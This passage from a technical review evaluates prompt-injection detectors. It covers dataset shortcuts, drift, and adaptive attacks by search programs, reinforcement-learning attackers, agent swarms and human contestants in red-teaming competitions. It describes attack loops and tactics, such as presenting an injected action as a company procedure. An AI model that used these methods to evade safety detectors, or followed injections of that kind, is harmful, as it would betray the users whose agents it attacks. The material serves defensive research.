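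Fomin measured performance by the AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious text a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. With random splits, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then left out each dataset in turn, training the probe on the others and testing it on the one left out. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Some of the drop may come from combining the scores of separately trained probes, whose scales can differ, but accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by 1 to 25 points.

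The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the Enron collection, a large set of real office mail, when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. Without the Enron emails, most of the emails left in the training data carried injections, so the probe may have learned to treat email itself as suspicious.

Fomin found that datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to name the source of a text was right 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only benign texts, so in those cases recognising the source was enough to get the label right. To find features that worked this way, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts a model's activations into many separate features that are meant to be easier to interpret. Each feature j received a retention score:

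r_j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of w_j^(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the weight the detector gives the feature when trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is the weight when dataset i is left out. A score near 1 means the feature is useful whichever dataset is left out, while a low or negative score means its usefulness depends on one particular dataset. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 scored below 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 22 for Gemma 3 27B. The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the share for Llama ranges from 14% to 56% under other reasonable cut-offs.

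Removing all 14 of these shortcuts from the Llama detector changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, so it is not clear that the shortcuts caused the drop in performance. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight. The best improved accuracy by 0.7 points and the worst reduced it by 1.75.

The dated jailbreak study may have a similar weakness. Its benign prompts all came from WildChat, and nearly all its jailbreaks came from elsewhere. A detector could have reached some of its very high scores by telling the sources apart, and the differences between them would probably last for all ten months. The frozen detector's scores may therefore have fallen more slowly than its ability to recognise jailbreaks.

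### How released detectors perform on unfamiliar data

Fomin ran several released detectors on the same collection. Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 37.3% of indirect injections and 0.4% of benign texts, whereas Groq lists a 97.5% true positive rate for it at a 1% false positive rate. The second version of ProtectAI's classifier flagged 8% of indirect injections and 4.2% of benign texts. The deepset classifier caught almost all the indirect injections, but it also flagged 82.4% of benign texts, which would make it useless for filtering email. These results show that a developer's published score can be a poor guide to performance on other data, but they don't measure how much accuracy the detectors lost on unfamiliar material, because Fomin did not control what they had trained on.

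Changing the test material made a much bigger difference to Meta's first Prompt Guard than nine months of drift made to the frozen detector. Three teams tested Prompt Guard at a false positive rate of about 1%. Meta reported a true positive rate of 71% on its own data, Piet and colleagues measured 86.9% on the dated jailbreaks from 2023, and Jacob and colleagues measured 12.8% on prompt injections.

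Jacob and colleagues tested their own detector, PromptShield, on datasets that did not overlap with its training datasets. They also used different phrases to introduce the injected instructions in training and testing. But the main attack techniques stayed the same, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions or pretending that its first task was complete. The 94.8% true positive rate therefore measures detection of attacks with new wording and in new documents, not of new techniques. They state that the training does not account for drift or for attacks optimised against the detector, and warn that performance may decline unless the developer keeps adapting the detector.

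Whether a detector catches an attack can depend more on the format of the text than on the attack's wording. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluated fifteen detectors, released from 2023 to 2026, on the outputs of tools used by AI agents. Every detector missed whole classes of injections unlike its training data. A controlled comparison of familiar and unfamiliar material showed that where a detector worked depended on the form of its training inputs, not on whether it had seen the same attack strings. A detector trained on single prompts could thus fail on a familiar attack inside the output of a calendar program. If so, connecting an assistant to a new tool could make its detector less accurate even if attackers changed nothing.

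### Leaving out an attack technique

Datasets differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a poor result on a new one. In a study of 5,441 artificial prompts, Akhi isolated the attack technique by keeping three kinds of attack out of training. The first was obfuscation, in which the attacker encodes the instruction, for example by reversing the text. The second was payload splitting, in which the attacker divides the instruction into parts for the model to reassemble. The third was attacks in other languages, but there were only eight examples, too few to conclude much.

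On a random split of the training data, the detector scored 100%, but that score is almost meaningless because about 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. On the test set with the withheld kinds of attack, accuracy was 75.5%. The detector caught every attack that used a familiar technique, 88% of the split instructions, and only 18% of the obfuscated ones. The overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of attacks in the test, and would have been lower with a larger share of obfuscated ones.

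Training on all of the prompts gave about the same accuracy as training on a quarter of them. This seems to contradict PromptShield, where increasing the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 examples raised the true positive rate from 62% to 94.8% at a 1% false positive rate. The results probably differ because PromptShield's test attacks used techniques that were also in its training data. More examples can teach a detector to recognise a known technique in new wording, but may not help it detect a technique that none of them contains.

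After Akhi added 24 obfuscated and split instructions to the training data, the detector's accuracy on a mix of benign prompts and the remaining attacks of those kinds rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The detector also improved on attacks built from templates it had not seen. This suggests that a company with human testers might need only a few reported attacks to teach a detector to recognise a new technique.

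The same 24 examples also made the detector flag far more harmless prompts. On a separate set of prompts with new structures, it caught 96% of malicious obfuscated prompts, up from 23%, but it also flagged 91% of harmless encoded prompts, up from 8%. The training data contained no harmless text in those formats, so the detector learned to treat encoding as a sign of an attack. Testing it only on the reported attacks would have missed this increase in false positives. ProtectAI's second classifier, which caught every obfuscated attack in the main test, also flagged 88% of the harmless encoded prompts.

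Some detectors also miss many injections written by people. On 60 such injections from deepset's public dataset, Akhi's detector caught 22% and the two ProtectAI classifiers caught 42% and 37%. The deepset classifier caught 98%, but it had trained on other prompts from the same dataset.

### Injections with dates

A dataset that is unfamiliar to a detector may still be older than some of its training data. When Fomin held out deepset's 2023 dataset, the probe's training data included emails from Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, whose dataset appeared in 2025. Next year's attacks may differ less from a detector's training data than another research group's dataset does, if most attackers keep copying existing attacks, or they may differ much more. Fomin acknowledges that the measured gap can be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on how well the datasets represent real traffic.

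*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection that could answer the question for prompt injection. It contains 38,675 pairs of web pages, of which 32,187 contain injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Each entry records the date of the observation. The team kept the injections unchanged and had a language model rewrite the rest of each page to protect privacy. The second page in each pair is a copy without the injection, so a detector cannot succeed just by recognising the type of page, one of the main shortcuts that Fomin found.

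The paper's main results do not compare earlier months with later ones. The team trained a small text detector on 29,500 pairs and tested it on the other 9,175. On HTML pages, the published accuracy implies a true positive rate of about 98% at a false positive rate of 1.35%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, prompted but not specially trained for the task, caught nearly as many injections but wrongly flagged 14% of clean pages. When the same pages were in Markdown, a simpler text format, the small detector's false positive rate rose to 7.4%, although it had also been trained on Markdown pages. Its advantage over GPT-6 Astra may be smaller on injections from another source, because its training and test pages came from the same collection.

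Researchers could now train a detector on injections from autumn 2025 and test it on those from summer 2026, but the result would be limited by how Chen and colleagues collected them. They started with pages that the agent's own classifier had flagged, plus a daily sample of pages that matched a list of 25 text patterns. Three language models then voted on which pages contained an injection. The collection therefore leaves out any attack that both the classifier and the patterns missed. Because the attacks most likely to defeat a detector are also the most likely to be missing, the test would probably underestimate how much the detector's performance declines over time. Having people check a random sample of unflagged pages would help show by how much, but the sample would have to be large because injections are so rare.

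### A longer record from malware detection

Malware researchers can draw on many years of dated samples. *DRIFT* (2026) examines domain names that malware generates automatically to contact the people who control it. The study trained detectors on names from a single year, starting with 2017, and tested them on names from each later year up to 2025. The share of malicious names they missed rose sharply as the gap between training and test years grew. Detectors trained on data from 2023 began with low error rates but got much worse within one or two years, so yearly retraining brought only a brief improvement.

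McFadden and colleagues studied drift and deliberate evasion together. They trained seven kinds of detector on Android apps from 2021 or 2022 and tracked their performance for up to three years. About a tenth of the apps in the data were malicious. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 100 for a perfect detector. Without retraining, the detectors averaged 80.4 in the first month but 26.7 over the whole period.

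The team compared this with monthly updates, each adding 400 newly labelled apps, and with adversarial training against an automated attacker. The table's last column gives the share of malicious apps that the attacker, in a separate run, got past the detector within 20 tries each.

| Training | F1 score over time | Malware that evaded detection within 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 26.7 | 93.9% |
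| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training at the start | 29.5 | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training at the start, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 20.6% |
| Adversarial training at the start and in every monthly update | 49.0 | 0.8% |

Monthly updates nearly doubled the F1 score but did little to prevent evasion. Adversarial training prevented almost all evasion but barely slowed the loss of accuracy on ordinary new malware. McFadden and colleagues describe keeping up with new malware and resisting evasion as largely orthogonal, meaning that improving one does little for the other.

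Even the results in the last row may be too optimistic, because the attacker learned its strategy at the start and never revised it. When the team trained the detector against only half of the available modifications, an attacker with full access to the detector got 8.7% of malicious apps past it using that half and 91.3% using all of them.

The dated jailbreak study measured only adaptation to drift, so its 99.7% is weak evidence of how the retrained detector would perform against someone trying to evade it. The comparison with malware is imperfect because an altered app must still run on a phone, which limits what its developer can change. A prompt injection attacker has more freedom, because the same instruction can be worded in many ways and a language model may follow any of them.

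## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the detector

A detector can catch saved attacks for years and still fail the first time someone deliberately tries to evade it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested this by attacking twelve published defences with programs and people that could see when an attempt failed and try again. Four of the defences were detectors: ProtectAI's second classifier, Llama Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard (a similar small model from a research group) and Google's proprietary Model Armor.

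### How the attacks adapt

Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a loop of four steps: propose, score, select and update. An attacker targeting an email assistant would write several versions of a malicious email (propose), send each to the protected assistant and judge how close it came to working (score), keep the best ones (select), and use what they learned to decide what to try next (update). A human tester does much of this by intuition. Automated attacks differ mainly in the update step. Some use reinforcement learning, in which each success or failure adjusts the parameters of the model that writes the attacks. Others keep the parameters fixed and change the examples given to the model.

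The team attacked the detectors with the second kind of program, which they call a search attack. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read a sample of earlier attempts with their results and wrote eight new ones. The program sorted attempts into a grid by length and by how much they differed from the others, and kept only the best one in each cell. A long, unusual message could therefore survive even when a short, blunt one worked better, which kept the program from repeatedly copying its most successful attempt.

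A second language model read the assistant's response and rated each attempt from 1 to 10. The program received this rating, the detector's confidence score, and whether the detector had raised an alarm. It needed this feedback because a record of success or failure alone would not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. For example, a change that lowers the detector's score from 0.99 to 0.70 counts as progress even if the detector still flags the message.

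The team ran the program on 80 AgentDojo scenarios from the office, chat and travel applications, with up to 800 queries to the protected assistant in each.

### Results for the four detectors

The table shows results for an assistant that runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced. The saved attack is a fixed template that comes with AgentDojo. Both attack success rates are shares of scenarios, and the median excludes scenarios where the search program never found a successful attack.

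| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Saved attack succeeded | Search program succeeded | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| ProtectAI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

PIGuard's results show how misleading a static test set can be. It stopped the saved attack in every scenario, but the search program still succeeded in 71% of them. Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor did little even against the saved attack. Out of 80 scenarios, Llama Prompt Guard 2 reduced the attack's successes by about three and Model Armor by about two.

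The team repeated the test with three other models, including Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. The table below shows the search program's success rate in each scenario.

| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 100% | 96% |
| ProtectAI | 90% | 81% | 94% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 61% | 64% |
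| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 94% | 75% | 99% | 95% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 82% | 82% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the saved attack in every scenario without any detector, so that test could not show whether a detector helped. PIGuard and Model Armor noticeably helped GPT-5 Mini resist the search program, while Llama Prompt Guard 2 made no difference. The increase from 75% to 81% with ProtectAI's detector probably comes from the team's decision to exclude scenarios in which that detector mistook the secret the attacker wanted for an attack and removed it.

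Many of the successful messages presented the attacker's action as a company procedure, or as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user asked. Real office mail contains plenty of such instructions, so a detector that sees only the text has little evidence that these messages are attacks. The program tried known techniques, such as encodings, other languages and fake system records, until it found wording that worked. It invented no obviously new techniques.

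These results do not show how much seeing the detector's score helped the attacker. Llama Prompt Guard 2 let most attacks through anyway, so an attacker trying only to fool the assistant might have done nearly as well. Repeating the search without the score would have shown how much it helped. Nasr and colleagues also report that their attacks got past combinations of detectors, but give no success rates for these combinations.

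### What filtering costs in ordinary work

The assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a detector and 39% with either ProtectAI's detector or PIGuard. If there were 97 tasks, which would fit these percentages, each detector reduced the number completed from 72 to 38. Across the four models, these two detectors reduced the completion rate by 19 to 39 percentage points, and Model Armor reduced it by 6 to 15.

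Llama Prompt Guard 2 had almost no effect. GPT-5 Mini even completed five more tasks with it than without it, so differences of that size are probably noise.

PIGuard's losses are striking because its developers designed it to avoid flagging harmless text. Part of the explanation may be that an agent reads several documents in the course of one task. If a detector wrongly flags each harmless document with probability f, and a task requires m documents, the chance of finishing without a false alarm is

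(1 − f)^m

If a detector has a false positive rate of 1%, an agent that reads ten documents will have no false alarms about 90% of the time. A rate of about 6% would spoil 47% of such tasks, roughly the share that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost with PIGuard. This estimate is rough because a detector tends to flag the same kinds of document repeatedly and some false alarms do no harm.

PIGuard's relatively good resistance therefore comes from a setting that few companies would accept. A higher threshold would restore some of the lost tasks but also let more attacks through, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would then still resist attacks better than other detectors. A fair comparison would require setting the detectors, before the attack begins, so that each loses the same number of ordinary tasks.

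### People against the search program

The team also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges paired an AgentDojo scenario with a model that either had a defence or did not. Contestants typed a message into a web page and watched the assistant's reasoning and actions as it responded. They did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

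A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens. The shortest successful attack in each challenge also won $200, but another contestant could take that prize by finding a shorter one. The overall winner received $8,000.

The contestants and the search program both attacked 29 of the same scenarios, which covered detectors, prompt-based defences and specially trained models. In each one, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search program succeeded in 20 (69%). Its success rate was lower than in most of the detector tests, probably because several of the 29 scenarios used GPT-5 models, which are harder to attack.

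This comparison favours the people because it counts a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded. If 200 people attempt a scenario and each has a 2% chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. A crowd can therefore break nearly every scenario even if the typical person in it is much worse than the program.

Counting queries does not give a fair comparison between the human attackers and the automated one. Nasr and colleagues note that the best participant needed as few as 50 queries, while the program was limited to 800, but 200 people making 50 attempts each would use 10,000 in total.

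The search program ran only once per scenario, and its results vary a great deal between runs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested a similar search method on 80 AgentDojo task pairs without detectors. Against GPT-5, the average attack worked 4.7% of the time. After four independent runs, with six trials of each resulting attack, at least one trial had succeeded on 30% of the task pairs. Some of that increase comes from repeating the same attack, but it suggests that one run understates what a patient attacker could do.

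Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best reached 75%, apparently about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two contestants. This is weak evidence that a skilled person was better, because there were few scenarios and the best of the three contestants was picked after the results were known. Contestants also spent more time on some scenarios than on others, while the program had the same limit on each.

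The contestants and the program also had different information. Contestants saw the assistant's reasoning and could apply what they learned in one scenario to the next, but they did not see the detector's score. To earn points, they also had to write attacks that let the assistant finish the user's task, whereas the program only had to achieve the attacker's goal. Some of these differences helped the contestants and others hindered them, and nobody has measured by how much. The contest's clearest result is that a large group of motivated people broke all 29 defended scenarios between them.

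### Why attacks succeeded more often with a detector present

The organisers ran the same scenario with and without each defence and published the share of attack submissions that succeeded. On five of the six models, that share was higher with Llama Prompt Guard 2 than without it.

| Assistant's model | With Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Without the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.8% | 9.3% |
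| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Command A Reasoning | 12.0% | 5.4% |
| Grok 4 | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low reasoning | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium reasoning | 1.3% | 1.4% |

ProtectAI's detector produced a similar pattern. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, the rate rose from 12.8% to 32.5%.

This result is more likely to come from differences between the submissions to the two versions of each challenge than from the detectors helping attackers. A detector removes suspicious text before the assistant reads it and leaves everything else alone, so it has no obvious way to make a given attack more likely to work.

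The prize rules encouraged contestants who found a working attack to submit shorter and shorter versions of it, many of which would also work. Contestants could also reuse an attack from the other version of the same challenge. Suppose they make 900 failed submissions and 100 successful ones without the detector, a success rate of 10%. When they then face the version with the detector, they already know what works, so they reach 100 successes after 300 failures, a rate of 25%. Even if the detector caused 50 of those failures, the published figures would make it look harmful.

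Differences between contestants would have a similar effect. A few beginners sending hundreds of hopeless messages can lower the attack success rate for one version and not the other. To measure the detector's effect, the organisers could have replayed the same messages with and without it, or randomly assigned each contestant to one version.

### The case for keeping a detector

A detector's vendor or operator could argue that most attackers are not research teams with 800 attempts per target. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling detectors useful but limited because they are easy to install and can stop some unsophisticated attacks. Their results support this more strongly for some detectors than for others. PIGuard stopped every saved attack, and ProtectAI's detector stopped half of those that had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both greatly disrupted ordinary tasks. The two detectors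 that caused less disruption stopped very few attacks.

Detectors can also make attacks take more queries. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries to the first success rose from 13 to between 21 and 46, depending on the detector. The real increase for PIGuard is larger, because its median excludes the 29% of scenarios that the program never broke. With GPT-5 Mini, however, the median fell from 58 to 45 when Llama Prompt Guard 2 was added, so small changes in this measure may mean little.

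Extra attempts matter more to a criminal than to a researcher if each one risks discovery. If every failed email has a 5% chance of prompting an investigation, an attacker has a 36% chance of going unnoticed through 20 failures but only a 10% chance through 45. This added risk depends on someone reading the alerts, and it disappears if the attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the whole system.

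Attackers can rehearse most easily when they know exactly what the user will ask. Hofer and colleagues also optimised attacks to work across many tasks rather than for a single request. Against GPT-5, these attacks still worked on new combinations of tasks in the applications used for optimisation, but never in the travel application, which the team had left out. In another test, gradient-based attacks developed on a small open model worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5. The experiments included no detectors, but they suggest that a company benefits somewhat from limiting how often outsiders can query its system.

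### Attackers built in 2026

Several teams have since built stronger automated attackers. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses reinforcement learning and has access only to the protected assistant's output, not the detector's score. The team tested it against PIGuard, Meta's Prompt Guard and DataSentinel on 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions about documents. Averaged over the 13 sets, the results again showed a trade-off. Defences that preserved the assistant's ordinary performance were easy to break, while those that resisted better also blocked a lot of harmless text. The assistant's model had only 4 billion parameters, so it gave the detectors little help.

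PISmith also shows how easily a poor attacker can make a defence look strong. When a defence blocks nearly everything, ordinary reinforcement learning has almost no successes to learn from, and the attacker soon settles on one unproductive style. Yin and colleagues rewarded variety to prevent this, and gave rare successes extra weight in training:

weight = 1 + (w_max − 1) · (τ − r) / τ

Here r is the share of recent attempts that succeeded, τ is the level below which successes count as rare, and w_max is the largest allowed weight, for example 5. A success counts three times as much as usual when r is half of τ, and the usual amount once r reaches τ. Against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, a single attempt succeeded on average 5% of the time with ordinary reinforcement learning and 87% of the time with both changes. A developer who had used the ordinary method might have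 concluded that the defence was nearly secure.

An attack success rate is also a poor measure of how many different techniques still work. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test that used ASPIRE, another automated attacker, to compare PIGuard with two other defences. PIGuard reduced the attack success rate the most, but it removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, each defined as a combination of attack method, consequence and setting. None of the three defences reduced the number of methods that worked in at least one case. An attacker blocked in one setting could therefore try the same technique in another.

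The choice of techniques can change the result too. If R_c is the share of scenarios in which a system resists the best attacks of type c, then testing only a subset S of all types C gives

min over S of R_c ≥ min over C of R_c

so an incomplete test can only make the system look as strong as it is or stronger. A general automated attack can also miss a weakness by spreading its effort too thinly. Damianakis and Psounis give the example of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which resisted a general adaptive attack in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker concentrated on making injected text look like a separate turn in the conversation. The 71% success rate against PIGuard is best read as a minimum for the same reason.

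Most of these programs generate their attacks from scratch or start from stock templates. Chen and colleagues built BrowseSafe-Adapt on their collection of injections from real websites. It first tries the injection found on the page and revises it only if the attack fails against the browser agent. This kind of test can measure how much adaptation improves an attack already in circulation.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) comes closest to repeating the 2025 experiment. It used the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with all the external defences that Google's cloud service includes. Its attacker broke 6 of the 80 within 25 queries each, and an older public attack program broke 2.

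This looks like a large improvement on 2025, when the search program broke 90% of scenarios protected by Model Armor, including roughly 45% of all scenarios within about 22 queries. But the result cannot show how much of the improvement came from a detector, because the newer test used a different model, a different attacker and a much smaller limit on queries, and the team did not run the same scenarios with the external defences turned off.

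Kurakin and colleagues switched those defences off for their main experiments, which used 100 new scenarios with harmless goals, such as recording someone's blood pressure. Up to 16 AI agents attacked each scenario together, sharing notes and a list of their best attempts. Within 150 queries, agents running on Gemini 3.6 Flash broke 24% of the scenarios defended by Gemini 3.8 Flash, while agents running on the newer Gemini 4 Argon broke 66% against the same defending model. A frozen detector may also become less effective simply because attackers get better models.

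### Whether people still have the advantage

In 2025 human attackers probably had an edge over automated ones, if only because so many people were attacking. By late 2026 that edge had shrunk or disappeared in tests with fixed scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks people wrote for Gray Swan's public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their own agents, using Gemini 4 Argon, broke 34% of scenarios defended by the same model within 320 queries.

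Those two figures are not directly comparable. The human attacks were saved from earlier models and nobody revised them for the new ones, while the agents could adapt to their target. The scenarios and goals also differed. People attacking Gemini 4 Argon directly might do much better than 1%.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's automated attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find situations or kinds of attack that the program misses.

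Automated attackers can learn from one scenario to the next if they are designed to. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon's success rate after 150 queries rose from 66% to 95% when it could add each successful strategy to a shared list that began empty. The 2025 contestants could already learn this way. No published study seems to give people and a modern automated attacker the same information, time and number of attempts against the same detector.

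## Public competitions as a record of human attack testing

The largest records of human attack testing come from public competitions, whose organisers log failed attempts as well as successful ones. Companies under real attack rarely have such logs. The competition records can help show whether people run out of attacks after weeks on the same target, and whether their attacks still work on later systems. They are less informative about detectors, because most competitions tested models without them.

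### Whether contestants run out of attacks

Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and covered 22 models and 44 scenarios. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed in every kind of scenario it faced. According to Gray Swan, the attack success rate ranged from 1.47% to 6.49% across models.

Contestants could play the user or hide instructions in material the assistant read, such as log entries, so the totals include direct and indirect injections and some jailbreaks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that indirect attacks succeeded much more often than direct ones, with average success rates of 27.1% and 5.7%. These rates are probably not measured per attempt, because the overall average in the same breakdown is 12.7%, nearly four times what the totals imply.

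In late 2025, Gray Swan ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition for indirect injections only. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which assistants used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In one, the user asks for any urgent emails, and the attacker controls part of a marketing message. The attacker wins if the assistant marks an email about an important deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. A program checked for the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also checked that the assistant's reply did not reveal the attack.

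Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds, and against Opus in 13 of them.

The success rate here also depends heavily on the unit. Contestants could try an attack, read the assistant's response and decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, a quarter of the total, so the success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission. The per-attempt rate counts unsubmitted attempts as failures, although a judge might have passed some of them.

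For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts:

S(n) ≈ y · n

S(n) is the number of successes after n attempts, and y is the yield (successes per attempt). If contestants had been using up a limited supply of attacks, the line would have flattened. For Opus 4.5, the yield was about one success per 200 attempts, or roughly 60 successes in 12,000 attempts.

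This is good evidence that three weeks of work by hundreds of people did not exhaust the models' weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that contestants kept finding new techniques. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an old attack with one word changed counted as a new success. If contestants discovered ten techniques in the first half of a contest and two in the second, but used whatever they knew to score 100 successes in each half, the line would be straight even though discovery had slowed.

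New scenarios were also added partway through, which let contestants try techniques they already had on new targets. For several models, successful attacks began to accumulate faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that contestants had found an effective technique and were reusing it. Nobody repaired the models during the contest. If a company fixes weaknesses as testers report them, the rate of successful attacks could fall quickly, or not at all if the fixes are narrow.

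### How much depends on a few people

The 50 most active contestants in the Arena, about a tenth of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of both attempts and successes. They averaged about 4,800 attempts and 152 successes each, while the other contestants averaged 79 attempts and two to three successes.

Figures like these are often a sign of rare skill, but differences in effort would explain them equally well. If the same 50 people lead both counts, they and the other participants had the same success rate, about 3.2% of attempts. The 50 may have been more skilled but chosen harder targets, which would hide the difference in skill, but the totals can't show whether this happened.

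The evidence for skill is better for general techniques. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks, all written by one person, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. The group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The next three groups also came from one person each.

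Without that one entrant, the contest might have missed its most general attack. If four people in 464 can find such an attack, a company that picks ten testers at random from the same population has only about an 8% chance of including at least one of them. Companies can improve their odds by recruiting from the top of the leaderboard, as Gray Swan did when it hired one of the leaders of the Agent Red Teaming challenge.

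That contestant tied for first place with 924 distinct successes and came fourth on speed. Since 924 is 44 times 21, at least four people seem to have broken every scenario on all but one of the models, or something close to it. A capped score cannot distinguish between the best attackers once they reach the cap, or show any further improvement in their skill.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The best performer on the company's original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading chatbots to break their rules, but attacks on agents take more technical work, such as setting up a website that the agent will visit. Gray Swan's online community has stayed at about 15,000 people, though Fredrikson said it would be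 shrinking if the company had not worked to keep it engaged. If attacks succeed less often in future contests, the reason could therefore be that contestants are less skilled, rather than that models are harder to attack.

### Attacks on an email assistant with named defences

Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off their filters for the Arena, so its results do not show how well detectors work. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest is more useful for judging them. Its email assistant ran on one of two small models from 2024, Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*). Contestants had to write a single email that made the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. They knew which defence they faced but could not see the assistant's reply.

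The contest used four defences, separately and together. Spotlighting marks the emails as data and adds an instruction not to obey anything inside the marks. Prompt Shield is a Microsoft classifier, and TaskTracker is a probe that compares the model's activations before and after it reads the emails. LLM Judge is a language model prompted to look for attacks. The organisers set the detectors to flag fewer than 5% of harmless texts.

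The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Only 0.8% of its 370,724 submissions succeeded, but contestants often developed an attack against one defence and then reused it on others, so success per submission is a poor way to compare the defences. Abdelnabi and colleagues instead calculated what share of the teams that tried eventually succeeded. The table gives this share for GPT-4o-mini at the fourth level, where the attacker also had to extract a figure from another email. The last column covers all four levels and both models, but only teams that eventually succeeded.

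| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average tries before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
| LLM Judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All four together | 16.6% | not reported |

Combining the defences clearly helped, though less than if they had failed independently. Multiplying the four separate attack success rates gives 4.4%, about a quarter of the measured 16.6%. A team that could beat one defence was probably more likely to beat the others, and the teams that attacked the full combination may have been stronger than average.

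The average number of tries depends heavily on a few very persistent teams. For Prompt Shield, the standard deviation is 426, nearly five times the average of 89, so a typical team needed far fewer tries. Teams also learned as they progressed, needing an average of 157 tries against Prompt Shield at the first level and only about 50 at each later one. Against the LLM Judge, the average fell from 677 at the first level to 225 at the second, then rose back above 500.

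In the submission log, detectors flagged about 183,000 emails, of which 21,400 would otherwise have made the assistant send exactly what the attacker wanted. Another 3,000 emails succeeded undetected. The detectors therefore stopped nearly nine in ten of the emails that would have worked, but most teams that took on Prompt Shield at the fourth level eventually got past it.

Evading a detector also seems to make an attack less effective. The assistant tried to send an email in 19% of the cases where a detector had flagged the message, but in only 4% of the cases where none had. Some messages were probably worded too mildly either to trigger a detector or to influence the assistant. The undetected group may also have contained more half-hearted attempts, which would exaggerate the difference.

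Microsoft then ran a second phase from March to April 2025. For this phase, the organisers updated Prompt Shield, rewrote the LLM Judge's instructions, blocked known attacks and their paraphrases, and replaced spotlighting. They also dropped two of the four levels. The success rate per submission fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. The stronger defences probably contributed to the fall, but because so much changed at once, nobody can tell which changes mattered or how much of the fall came from a different mix of teams and levels.

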